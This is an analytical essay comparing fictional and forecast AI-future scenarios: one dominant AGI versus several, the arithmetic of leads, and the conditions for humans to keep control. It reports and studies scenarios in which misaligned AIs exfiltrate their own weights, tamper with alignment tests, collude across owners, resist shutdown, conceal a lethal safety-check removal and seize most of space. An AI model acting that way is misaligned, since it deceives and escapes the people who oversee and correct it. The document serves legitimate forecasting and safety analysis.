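| Computing Counsel | AI advisers, number unspecified | Owner unspecified; companies compete fiercely |

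**Core Central**, by seven Cambridge researchers, shared second place. In its world, the largest supercomputer ever built lies underground in Marie Byrd Land, a part of Antarctica that no country claims. It houses Core Central, which directs continental and regional "Cores" that run local administration. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) explains that the lower Cores are largely autonomous because of physical limits on how much one machine can process and how quickly it can communicate. Other Cores specialise in different parts of society. Ordinary people seldom notice this system and deal instead with Avatars, friendly embodied AIs that work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats.

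The location suggests that the team did not want any one power to own the system. A UN agency, the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, oversees Core Central, and its officers make sure that Core Central considers the values of many cultures. But an AI system created the agency, and some of its officers are Avatars, which are in constant contact with the Cores and receive instructions, so Core Central partly supervises itself. Human staff could correct for this only if they had their own information and the power to overrule Core Central.

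The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* page on Core Central describes a world that eventually moves beyond nation states, with a single AGI as its "governance model". This is close to the world government that Aguirre said the rules excluded. The judges evidently did not object, and the entry may fit the rules, since the US, the EU and China could still be in balance in 2045 while a machine takes over the real administration.

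**To Light**, which won first prize, also ends with one AGI, but by a different route. Mako Yass of Auckland, who wrote it alone, discussed it in an episode of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* series. He entered because other people called the rules impossible to meet, and he saw holes in their argument. In his world, researchers learn to read an AI's knowledge directly, without going through the part that communicates with people, so they can find out what it predicts will happen if they release it. A team might report, for example, that a new system predicts human extinction within 50 years of its release.

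Findings like this frighten governments and companies into forming the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence, a global alliance that builds a safe AGI. Virtual reality makes the alliance easier to form. By 2037 the average user spends nearly 90% of waking hours in virtual reality, using devices like ordinary glasses. Yass suggested that rival organisations could hardly stay separate, or run an arms race, if their staff were in effect always in the same room. That seems optimistic, since people who share a building can keep secrets from one another.

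The alliance eventually stops owning the AGI. Yass found it hard to write an outcome that everyone would accept, and concluded that there should be no real difference between human control and control by an AGI that truly has people's interests at heart. If people give such an AGI control, he said, it "hands the control right back". In the end, the AGI merges with humanity, which removes the problem of ownership, but only after it has worked out how to combine the conflicting wishes of everyone alive. Yass considered how to do this an open question and wanted far more research on it.

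In Wagner's world, **Peace Through Prophecy**, AI eventually comes under joint control. Many organisations develop it in the 2020s with little coordination, and governments later nationalise most of the leading laboratories. Then the American and Chinese militaries come close to war. Each side's AI systems interpret the other's movements as aggression and recommend a stronger posture, which the other side's systems take as further aggression. Both countries briefly believe they are being invaded, and nobody on either side fully understands the systems.

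The shock leads to the Delhi Accords, a treaty that Wagner compared to the controls on nuclear weapons and uranium, though with a wider scope. All the leading projects merge into one international programme to make AI safe, and governments suppress advanced research outside it. The treaty also includes measures to prevent AI from overturning the system of states or making economies extremely unequal. In 2045, individuals and companies can use AI of nearly human ability over the internet, but they cannot access the hardware or source code. A few systems slightly beyond human level do medical and safety research under strict limits. Several AGIs therefore exist, but the states jointly own and control the important ones.

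Wood's world starts with rival companies. From the late 2020s, developers build a rule into every advanced AI that it may use only resources explicitly given to it, and may not seize or manipulate those of another AI. This prevents a strong system from taking over weaker ones. The AIs can still trade, and they offer one another services so often that the boundaries between them blur. By the 2040s, people no longer speak of "the Alphabet AGI" or "the Tencent AGI", only of "the AGI".

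Wood's world has a single AGI, but political leaders in different parts of the world put it to different uses. His short answer does not settle what happens if American and Chinese leaders give it conflicting orders. Something must decide between them, and whoever or whatever decides has more power than either government. The companies' loss of control also needs explaining. Wood described a small number of companies owning the best AI systems in the 2020s, and governments later closing tax loopholes and redistributing wealth, but taxing the owners of an AGI is much easier than taking it away from them.

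**Digital Nations**, which shared third prize, has many AIs and no obvious owner. Conrad Whitaker, Tracey Kamande and Dexter Findley wrote it while living in Kenya. Two of them described its "digital persons" in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* series. These are AIs modelled on biological brains that run on a new kind of computer, and humans raise them in digital nurseries instead of training them on data. A strict upbringing makes them stunted or even suicidal, so their carers give them the freedom to argue, make mistakes and learn. This raises the question of whether anyone may own such a being, which Earth 2045 avoids.

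Some digital persons start nations without territory and invite humans to join. The idea begins with Tonga, which the UN recognises as a digital nation after rising seas drive most of its people abroad. Whitaker guessed that there might be about as many digital nations in 2045 as ordinary ones today, but doubted that 200 of them could be really powerful. People can belong to several digital nations and leave when they like, so leaders have to persuade them rather than compel them.

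A world of many AGIs needs some reason why none of them races ahead of the others. In Digital Nations, the reason is that digital persons are reluctant to upgrade themselves quickly in case they lose their sense of who they are. This would hold back most of them, but not an exceptional one that did not care, and one might be enough to upset the balance.

**Computing Counsel** also won a third prize, and its rivals are mostly companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023) page describes a contest between advertisers and makers of ad filters that escalates until it destroys the internet as we know it. Companies try to redistribute their competitors' wealth to their own customers. AI systems give people better data and advice, and later become beings people can have genuine relationships with. The page does not specify how many top systems there are or who owns them, but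 this future is clearly more commercial than the others. It also has an arms race that the organisers apparently did not count as a major one.

### What the rules settled and what the entrants chose

The organisers required every world to have safe AGI, peace between the great powers and a life worth living, so agreement between entrants on those points is not evidence that such a future is likely. Entrants were free to choose how many AGIs there are, who owns them and how they are controlled, which makes those choices more informative.

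None of the six worlds clearly has separate American, European and Chinese AGIs, as the 2019 scenario does. Wood's comes closest, because leaders in different places use the AGI for their own ends, but they all use the same merged system. The prompts probably discouraged separate AGIs, because entrants had to explain why rivals had not entered an arms race, which is much easier if the rivals share an AGI or nobody owns it. The sample is also small and unusual, since five of the six worlds won prizes, and the other teams may have divided AGI up quite differently.

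Several entrants independently used a frightening event to bring rivals together. In To Light, an AI forecasts human extinction. In Wagner's world, a war almost starts by accident, and in Wood's, there is a series of limited conflicts. The ban on catastrophes left entrants who wanted a shock little alternative to warnings and near misses, but they chose to include one, apparently because they did not believe governments would give up control of AGI otherwise. Earth 2045, by contrast, announces a treaty with no crisis to explain it.

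Entrants could also choose how difficult the world's problems were, and the commenter kokotajlod saw this as the contest's main weakness. He expected entrants to make takeoff slow and alignment easy, because that makes a good ending easier to reach. He compared the contest to asking people in January 2020 for hopeful stories about COVID-19. Writers would make the virus less infectious and masks more effective than they were, and a government that planned around the stories would choose the wrong policies. He wanted the judges to mark down entries that relied on such luck. An organiser agreed that luck was less useful to focus on than human action, and offered to consider changing the rules to emphasise this.

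Wagner argued that a detailed and unlikely story can still be a good way to describe a goal. The plan to build a private rocket, make it reusable and use the profits to reach Mars once sounded like science fiction too. This defence is reasonable when the unlikely part is something people can decide to do, such as signing the Delhi Accords, but not when it is a fact about AI that the signatories could not change, such as how quickly an AGI can improve itself.

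## One leading AGI or several

The worldbuilding contest's organisers fixed the balance of power in advance, so entrants did not have to consider whether one developer would leave the others behind. Without such a rule, writers' answers depend mainly on how far ahead the leader is, how fast AI improves, and how easily a rival can copy or steal the leader's system.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Whether a six-month lead over the next developer is long depends on how much AI improves in six months. If capability doubles every *d* months for both developers, and one is *L* months ahead, the leader's AI is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the other's. If capability doubles every three months, a six-month lead is two doublings, so the leader's AI is 4 times as capable. If it doubles every two weeks, the same lead is thirteen doublings, which makes the leader's AI about 8,000 times as capable.

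| Lead | Capability doubles every year | Every three months | Every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.06 times | 1.3 times | 4.5 times |
| Two months | 1.12 times | 1.6 times | 20 times |
| Six months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 8,000 times |

A one-month lead with two-week doublings puts the leader slightly further ahead than a six-month lead with three-month doublings. Two writers who assume different doubling times can therefore agree that a race is close and still disagree about whether anyone wins it.

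These factors are less precise than they look, because capability has no agreed unit. Doubling the computing power used to train a model doesn't make it twice as good. Release dates can also hide a lead. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that China's DeepSeek released R1 only a month after OpenAI's comparable o1, but that OpenAI had probably had a similar model in-house for some months.

The table also assumes that both developers' capabilities grow at the same steady percentage rate, so the ratio between them never changes. In a more general model, capability *C* grows at the rate dC/dt = kC^p, where *k* sets the speed and *p* measures how strongly a more capable AI speeds up its own improvement. A steady percentage rate corresponds to p = 1.

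If *p* is below 1, returns diminish and the pursuer catches up in relative terms. With *p* = 1/2, capability grows as the square of time, so a developer who starts six months late has 25% of the leader's capability one year into the leader's takeoff and 81% after five years. If *p* is above 1, growth keeps accelerating and in theory becomes infinite on a particular date. With *p* = 2, a developer with a six-month lead is 1.5 times as capable as its pursuer one year before that date and 7 times as capable one month before it. Physical limits would stop the growth short of infinity, but a small lead could become decisive well before they did.

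Copying can shorten a lead whatever the value of *p*. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. Rivals can also hire away researchers who know the leader's methods, or wait for a developer to publish its weights. However, a rival that gets the weights still lacks the leader's hardware, and will fall behind again if hardware was what slowed it down.

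### *AI 2027*: an American leader and a Chinese pursuer

*AI 2027* applies this reasoning to a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind. China has only 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power, largely because of American export controls, so its leaders start to pool the country's AI research around DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that can triple the speed of OpenBrain's work on algorithms.

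By August, DeepCent has cut OpenBrain's lead to two months but can't close the gap. OpenBrain uses 20% of the world's computing power and DeepCent 10%. OpenBrain's AIs now speed up its research 25 times, and DeepCent's only 10 times. At OpenBrain's pace, two months of research covers what used to take about four years, so the shorter lead still matters. The lead then starts to grow again and reaches three months by November.

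Kokotajlo and colleagues agree with sceptics that limited hardware slows a takeoff, but they still expect a very fast one. In their scenario, OpenBrain in September runs 300,000 copies of a new model, Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. Their combined labour equals that of some 15 million researchers, yet algorithmic progress is only about 50 times as fast as normal, because the copies have to share the computers on which they run experiments.

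OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones they intended. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits according to their decision. The main argument for continuing to use Agent-4 is that DeepCent is only two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain, and Agent-5 gradually wins the trust of the US government. China asks for a pause and the US refuses. Both countries arm themselves on their AIs' advice, then sign a peace deal in 2029 that replaces those AIs with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1. The deal is really a bargain between the two misaligned AIs. Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in 2030.

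In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4 by then, and by December DeepCent has drawn level. To regain the lead, the US president shuts down the projects of the next five American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. By February 2028, OpenBrain's AIs speed up research by a factor of 200 and DeepCent's by 150. This ending concludes with a highly federalised world government and people settling the solar system.

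Neither ending leaves several independent AGIs. In the race ending, rival systems exist for about two years before they merge, and in the slowdown ending, a world government takes over from the competing powers. The two endings also don't carry equal weight as predictions. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

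A scenario's starting point also matters. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain starts with two American competitors, each only a month behind.

### Five scenarios and ten endings

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios that differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. It treats both factors as sliding scales and places the scenarios on them approximately. Each scenario splits into two endings, and the report does not choose a single most likely path.

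| Scenario | Who leads | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Many developers, none with an AGI | AI becomes an ordinary, useful tool | Hackers exploit a freely downloadable model |
| Big AI | Three American companies | AI agents do about 40% of US cognitive work | The companies force governments to weaken laws |
| Diplomacy | US and Chinese companies, with limits on releases | A treaty licenses a few companies | Distrust revives the race |
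| Arms Race | Secret US and Chinese state-backed projects | War over Taiwan | Three blocs in an uneasy balance |
| Take-off | One US and one Chinese company | AIs run a rich world mostly for people's benefit | Misaligned AIs take over |

The number of owners depends on whether one counts countries or companies. The Centre for Future Generations' website describes centralised development as having a single dominant actor, yet in the Centre's Big AI scenario three companies hold about 85% of the world market for advanced AI. All three are American, so the scenario is unipolar by country but multipolar by company. It also has no AGI in the full sense, because the agents still need human oversight. RAND's eight scenarios also vary in how centralised AGI development is.

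*Arms Race* includes a theft much like the one in *AI 2027*. In both stories, the theft removes much of the American lead while leaving in place the advantages that produced it. In *Arms Race*, China takes the weights of several American models in early 2027 and has caught up by June, though it struggles to run them efficiently on its own chips. Within about a year it is somewhat behind again, because it has weaker infrastructure and lacks the American engineers' practical know-how.

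The "Multipolar World" ending of Arms Race is the closest of the ten to Earth 2045, with American, European and Chinese blocs. In it, China blockades Taiwan and threatens nuclear action, the US agrees to pause some military AI programmes if China does the same, and the EU helps to organise inspections. European leaders then argue that they cannot monitor systems they don't understand. The US and China let the EU develop advanced AI if they can jointly oversee its supply chains. This explains the third owner more fully than the 2019 timeline does, but the European system depends on permission from the other two.

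*Take-off* depicts rapid progress that doesn't leave one winner. By mid-2028, the American company FrontierAI and the Chinese company UnboundAI have both almost fully automated their research, and US officials have largely given up hope of a decisive advantage. The scenario differs from *AI 2027* mostly in how well the Chinese company keeps up. UnboundAI starts close behind, makes up for poor hardware with efficient algorithms, and gets five times as much computing power through an alliance that the Chinese president arranges. If export controls had limited China's computing power as much as they do in *AI 2027*, Özcan and colleagues would have struggled to keep the two companies level.

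In the darker ending of Take-off, the misaligned AIs have conflicting goals but avoid open conflict because they fear destroying one another. They agree to build a single successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals. This is nearly the same bargain as Consensus-1. The similarity is not independent support for the idea, since the Centre for Future Generations thanks Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland for advising on its scenarios.

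### The argument for one dominant system

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He called an advantage large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage", and compared the length of the takeoff with the gap between projects. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects can go through it at the same time. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

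Bostrom's reasoning is sound, but his conclusion depends on how fast the takeoff is and on whether the leader uses its advantage. The US tested an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and did not use that time to stop the Soviet programme. An AGI's owner might be just as unwilling to stop its rivals, although a misaligned AGI acting for itself might not be.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a story about one AI, called Sable, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They defend the choice in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*. Their best guess is that AI has not yet crossed some important threshold, like the one between chimpanzees and humans, and that one system will cross it before the others. They compare this to a nuclear reaction, where a small difference has a large effect. If each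 neutron produces 0.98 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, but at 1.02 it explodes. After 100 generations, the first reaction has shrunk to about 13% of its original size and the second has grown sevenfold.

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees shows why a rival who is nearly as capable may have far less power. But it applies only until the rival crosses the same threshold. Chimpanzees never did, but a competing AI company could, since it has similar chips, similar methods and often some of the same staff. If it takes six months to do so, the outcome again depends on how much the leader can do in that time.

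Yudkowsky and Soares also mention AlphaGo, the first AI to beat a professional player of the board game Go without a handicap, and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Each was almost alone in its class when it appeared. These examples show that one system can arrive well before its rivals, but they are poor evidence that it will stay ahead, since, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, many of OpenAI's competitors later caught up.

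Their second reason for having only one AI is that the story was easier to write. A story with several would need factions and internal politics, which they thought would distract readers. They also thought that having several would make little difference to the later stages, because a group of AIs could push humanity aside as well as one could. Because their choice was partly literary, the number of published stories with a single AI is weak evidence of how likely that outcome is.

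### The argument for several

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks the conditions for a single winner are hard to meet. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), he argues that the leader's doubling time must be much shorter than its lead, that its returns from improving itself must not diminish too quickly, and that it must turn its intelligence into power before its rivals catch up.

Millidge doubts the first condition because of hardware limits. Yudkowsky's early work assumed that an AGI might double its capability in seconds to hours, since processors perform billions of operations a second. Today's language models produce at most a few thousand tokens, or pieces of words, a second. When Millidge wrote, training a new model commonly took three to six months, so a developer with a six-month lead could train only one or two generations before its rival caught up. New chips and power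 stations also take months or years to build.

This argument depends on AIs continuing to improve in roughly the way they do now. Millidge admits that an AI might learn new skills continuously, as people do, or improve the software around a model without retraining it. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume something like this in *AI 2027*, where Agent-2 receives new weights every day and Agent-4 takes about three weeks to train. On that schedule, a lead of two or three months is enough time to train several generations.

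The evidence on returns to intelligence is indirect. Millidge cites scaling laws, the measured relationship between the resources used in training and a model's errors. Developers have to double the resources for each further constant reduction in error, so returns diminish steeply. Algorithms also seem to have improved by a roughly constant percentage a year while the field's workforce and funding grew fast, which suggests that each improvement takes more effort than the last. Moore's law, the long exponential growth in the power of computer chips, may be a counterexample, but only if the effort put into chip research did not also grow exponentially. Scaling laws describe what happens when developers add resources to a given method, so they can't show how quickly a self-improving AI would run out of better methods to find. Millidge leans only weakly against explosive growth.

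Even a much more intelligent AI would need time to win. Elections take place every few years, and Millidge doubts that an AI could earn enough money within months to outbid everyone else for staff and computers. A cyberattack would be faster and could delete a competitor's models or secretly corrupt its training, but the competitor could defend itself with a nearly equal AI. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by 25% and later by 40%, but never stop it. If this is realistic, hacking can lengthen a lead without making it decisive.

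A leader could also win gradually. If bigger systems grow faster because they have more resources, an early lead widens until nobody can resist the leader. Millidge compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, where the largest empire tends to keep extending its lead. He adds that AGIs might grow larger than human organisations before becoming hard to manage, since they could exchange internal data directly and their parts might have fewer conflicts of interest.

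He answers that when people play such games against one another, the weaker players unite against the strongest. How well this works depends on the size of the lead. If strengths simply add up, five equal rivals can together outweigh a leader four times as capable as any one of them. Against a leader 8,000 times as capable, no realistic coalition would be large enough. Coalitions can therefore preserve a balance after a slow takeoff, but can't create one after a very fast takeoff.

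To form a coalition against the leader, its rivals must also be free to choose sides. In *AI 2027*, the five American companies trailing OpenBrain might have opposed it, but their government transfers most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The other possible coalition member is DeepCent, a Chinese project that American companies could hardly join against their own government. Six competing American companies can thus become a single national project without any AI defeating another.

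Millidge also points out that AGIs might escape a stalemate by agreeing, for instance, to divide the resources of space in proportion to their power on Earth. Such a deal could leave several AGIs in place for a very long time. It could also lead to a merger, as with Consensus-1, if each side trusted a shared successor more than it trusted the other to keep its promises.

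## What must hold for people to stay in control

Whether a race leaves one owner or several, people are in control only if they can direct, correct and stop the AGIs they own. Earth 2045 and most of the contest worlds take this for granted. The assumption breaks down into five premises:

- Each owner can direct its own AGI.
- It is clear who the owner is when a company builds an AGI and a state commands it.
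- AGIs with different owners do not make common cause.
- The leading systems can stop newcomers.
- Owners can check that the others keep their agreements.

### Each owner can direct its own AGI

The Future of Life Institute wrote the premise that people stay in control into Earth 2045 by calling its most capable systems "human-controlled", and chose Comprehensive AI Services partly to make that description believable. Contest entrants had to explain for themselves how people stay in control, and some explained very little. *Team Harmonic AGI's Answers*, from another entry, credits a "master algorithm" called Unity Logic, which from 2022 turns developers away from optimising for speed, points and money and towards harmony. This invented algorithm answers the organisers' question but gives real developers nothing to try. The tests in To Light, which reveal what an AI expects to happen after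 its release, are also imaginary, but researchers could try to build them and would notice if they had failed.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses an economic model to show why an owner might lose control of an AI. The model describes a "jungle" in which nobody enforces property rights and the strong can take what the weak hold. The conditions for a person to lose everything by switching on an AI include the AI being stronger than that person. They also include the AI's goal being best served by more resources than that person and everyone no stronger hold in total. If those people hold 30 units and the AI could use 50, it has a reason to take all 30. An AI that could use only 10 units has no such reason, which supports Drexler's case for giving AI systems small, bounded tasks.

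One proposed remedy is an off-switch that the owner controls. The usual objection is that a superintelligent AI would foresee its use and remove it. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* cites a model in which the AI leaves the switch alone because its interests match the owner's and the owner may occasionally know something it doesn't. This incentive weakens as the AI learns more. In Earth 2045, the owners might know little that their superintelligences don't, except perhaps their own preferences.

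People other than the owner may also be able to direct an AGI. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that users can "jailbreak" any existing AI, that is, get round its developer's restrictions, unless the developer cripples its everyday usefulness. Keeping the model's weights secret doesn't prevent this, and a rival state would have far more reason than an ordinary user to look for a way to do it.

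*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI systems should remain tools under direct human control, with duties like those of a professional adviser. They would have to be loyal, be open about their actions, and get informed consent for important decisions. AI forecasts would help people understand what they were consenting to. Under the proposal, automation would reduce people's direct control over particular decisions, but the aim is to keep them in control of those that could leave them powerless. The proposal's weak point is its reliance on AI for the forecasts. An owner could check a system's record on short-term predictions, but a dishonest system might forecast accurately for years and then mislead its owner on a single, sufficiently important decision.

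### Tools tend to become agents

Most AIs in Earth 2045 are tools, which have no goals of their own. A common objection is that people will turn them into agents because agents are more useful. This may take little new research. An engineer can connect a service that plans to services that carry out the steps, feed the results back into the planner, and repeat the process until it reaches a goal. The combined system pursues a goal over time, even though its components may be unchanged.

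Competition makes it tempting to remove human reviewers. Suppose an AI takes one minute to do each step of a task and a person takes nine minutes to review it. Removing the reviewer makes the work ten times as fast. An owner who thinks a rival has already done so will find it hard to justify the delay, especially if the reviewer approves nearly every step.

The forum post *Against agents as an approach to aligned transformative AI* argues that agents do not seem strictly necessary for AI to transform the world, and that humans should supply the "volition". It suggests that simulators, models that imitate processes rather than pursue aims, could reach superhuman ability without becoming agents. The post is a self-described sketch, written in half an hour. Even if it is right that agents are unnecessary, people may still build them because they are cheaper or quicker.

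The law would have to require AIs built as tools to remain tools. The Earth 2045 document allows for this by describing most AIs as "constructed or required" to be tools. But such a law could last only if the owners could inspect one another's systems. Inspectors would also need to check how each system is run, since the same model can answer a single question or work unsupervised for a week.

### A company builds and a state commands

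The owner of an AGI may be hard to identify because legal ownership, political authority and technical access can belong to different people. Suppose a government orders an AGI to prepare a cyberattack, but the company that built it has forbidden such work. The system will follow whichever instruction it was trained to prioritize. Engineers may have set that priority months earlier, without expecting it to decide a dispute between their employer and the state.

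The American system in Earth 2045 has this problem. The US government doesn't sign a contract with Google until 2037, nine years after Google's Turing-test success, which gives Google time to become the stronger party. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some solutions, including agreements to share power after AGI, are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. On that view, 2037 is probably too late to start negotiating.

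A government can pass laws that bind a company with an AGI, and can take the company over if it has to. In *AI 2027*, the US president orders the transfer of computing power from five companies to a sixth. This works as long as officials understand what they are taking over and have people who can run it. A government that depends on the company's own staff, or on advice from the AGI, may get the buildings and the shares without gaining much control over the system.

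The duty of loyalty proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't settle who is in charge either. A lawyer normally can't represent both sides in a dispute, and a company and a state could easily be on opposite sides, so someone would have to decide in advance which of them the AGI serves. Forethought counts politicians and the heads of AI companies among those with the most power over the development of superintelligence, and wants them to be responsible, competent and accountable. An AGI that served one of these people perfectly would still be dangerous if nobody could hold that person to account.

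### AGIs of different owners do not make common cause

In Earth 2045, the leading AI systems negotiate the agreements between the three powers, so each power relies on its AI to bargain for it and not to strike a private deal with the other two. Wood's rule against seizing another AI's resources doesn't stop AIs from cooperating, and he presents the merging of the companies' AIs as a happy development. An owner that relied on its own AI to restrain a competitor's might not welcome the merger. Core Central avoids the problem by having one central AGI, although the Future of Life Institute praised the entry's realistic sense of "multipolarity and messiness".

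Rival AGIs can have a reason to collude even if some of their goals differ. If two of them expect their owners to replace them, each may gain from helping the other avoid replacement. If one side steals the other's AI, cooperation could become easier because a copy of that AI would be inside the thief's laboratory.

There is already evidence that AI agents can coordinate without permission. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board while trying to get past a hacking test. The agents all belonged to one company and were working on the same test, so the incident is only weak evidence that AIs with different owners would conspire.

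Collusion also requires trust. Two AIs willing to betray their owners have good reason to fear that they will betray each other, and the owners can make collusion harder by restricting communication and asking one AI to inspect another. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that groups of powerful agents can settle into arrangements other than subjugation or extermination. AGIs might include people in such an arrangement, but the argument concerns agents that are powerful relative to one another, so people would have to remain powerful enough to be worth including.

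### Three AIs make a bargain

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, explores such collusion in detail. It makes two main changes to *AI 2027*: OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and OpenBrain's misaligned model, Agent-4, resists when people decide to shut it down. The scenario keeps the original dates to avoid changing too much at once, but it also makes alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important. Its outcome therefore can't be attributed to the two main changes alone.

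In early 2027, China's DeepCent, more than six months behind, steals an OpenBrain model and renames it Deep-1. The American companies hurry to sell their own agents. A hospital network asks one of NeuroMorph's agents to update some software, and the agent removes a rarely used safety check to make the software run faster. Four intensive-care patients die. According to records, the agent knew about the danger and did not warn the engineers. In response, Congress requires companies to submit their models for government testing and spends $1.5 billion on research, including work on how to control AI. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%, while OpenBrain uses 3%.

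By September, Agent-4 is secretly working against OpenBrain. It expects its developers to find out, and it helps Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. DeepCent asks Deep-1 to study the copy. Deep-1 is also misaligned, and the two AIs agree to cooperate. To prevent betrayal, they make themselves dependent on each other, with many instances of both running throughout DeepCent's research.

In October, a whistleblower leaks OpenBrain researchers' fears about Agent-4 to the press. NeuroMorph and Elaris, which have already discussed joining forces, merge. NeuroMorph's shareholders receive 40% of the combined company, which adopts Elaris's model, Elara-3, as its only leading system. The president orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment. Agent-4 tampers with the evidence, so human experts find the results ambiguous, but the White House won't run an AI that is probably misaligned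 and orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. DeepCent also suspends its copies of Agent-4, but other copies have already escaped.

China now has the lead, thanks to an improved Deep-1 called Deep-2. The president arranges the sale of most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which in effect merges three American competitors into one national project by early November. A committee of officials and company leaders takes charge of decisions that affect national security. The US later gives close allies limited votes on the committee, so even more people share command of the American system.

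Agent-4 offers its services to several dozen governments, presenting itself as protection against American domination. The US threatens sanctions against any government that accepts, and offers a share of 15% of its AI computing power to countries that let American inspectors into their large data centres. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and begin to use Agent-4. On 4 December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response.

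Elara-3 persuades the US not to escalate. Agent-4 and Deep-2, which by now have access to weapons in several countries, then offer Elara-3 a bargain. They will leave Earth alone if they can have most of the rest of the universe. The three agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 25%, which it will look after for the US and its allies. Elara-3 reports everything to the White House, and officials accept the deal because they see no alternative. The other two AIs tell their host governments about a public arms-control treaty but not about the division of space.

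The three AIs design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both agreements. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and manufacturers need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. By the end of 2028 it is in place, and a speed limit on AI development has replaced a temporary ban. In later decades, Elara-3 helps to overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, which discover too late that Deep-2 and Agent-4 have abandoned them. Most countries' leaders had agreed to a much broader settlement than they realised. People settle the galaxies under an American-led world government, but they have permanently lost three-quarters of space.

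The division of space doesn't match the balance of power. In November, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at 10%, yet they end up with 75% of space. If Elara-3 cared only about its expected share, it should accept 25% only if its side had at most a 25% chance of winning everything in a war. It accepts 25% anyway because a war would kill people on Earth and because, like the humans it represents, it prefers a smaller certain gain to a gamble. The misaligned AIs are less troubled by destruction, so their threats are more convincing. An AI that faithfully represents humanity may therefore bargain badly against AIs that don't represent anyone.

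### What a close race changes

The scenario describes three effects of having several closely matched developers. The first is race pressure. Each company is afraid to slow down, so it uses more of its computing power to make AI more capable and less for alignment and control, which makes a catastrophe more likely. The scenario gives this effect little weight, though, because OpenBrain already devotes only 3% of its computing power to alignment in *AI 2027* and could hardly devote much less.

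Close competitors also release powerful models earlier, because they need revenue and investment. The author thinks this probably reduces the danger of loss of control and concentration of power, since the public and the government see what AI can do and demand more safety work. In the scenario, unemployment and the hospital deaths prepare people to take the leaked memo seriously. This benefit depends on a disaster big enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. One reader commented on the AI Futures Project page that four deaths would be forgotten after a day's news, and guessed that changing policy would take about 10,000 deaths.

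Greater variety among models has a less certain effect. Suppose each developer independently has a 50% chance of producing an aligned AGI. Going from one developer to three raises the chance that at least one AGI is aligned from 50% to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, but it raises the chance that at least one is misaligned by the same amount. Developers who use similar methods may fail together, which would reduce both probabilities.

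More variety is therefore good only if aligned AIs can restrain the others. In the AI Futures Project scenario, aligned AIs have an advantage because they don't have to keep up a false story, and because people who recognise them as trustworthy will give them more resources. Misaligned AIs have the advantage wherever attack is easier than defence, and they can act without anyone's permission. Elara-3 wins back the technical lead largely because the US gives it so much computing power, so an equally trustworthy AI in a country with fewer chips might have lost.

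Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the scenario's starting point, liked it but had reservations. So much political upheaval in a few months, followed by a grand treaty, seemed to him a little too fast and too optimistic. He thought the US might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have begun. He still took the scenario seriously because similar things happen quite often in his group's tabletop exercises. The exercises are only limited support, since their designers largely share the scenario's assumptions. He also conceded that Agent-4 gives up too easily in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and that he hadn't thought carefully about two misaligned AIs cooperating after a theft.

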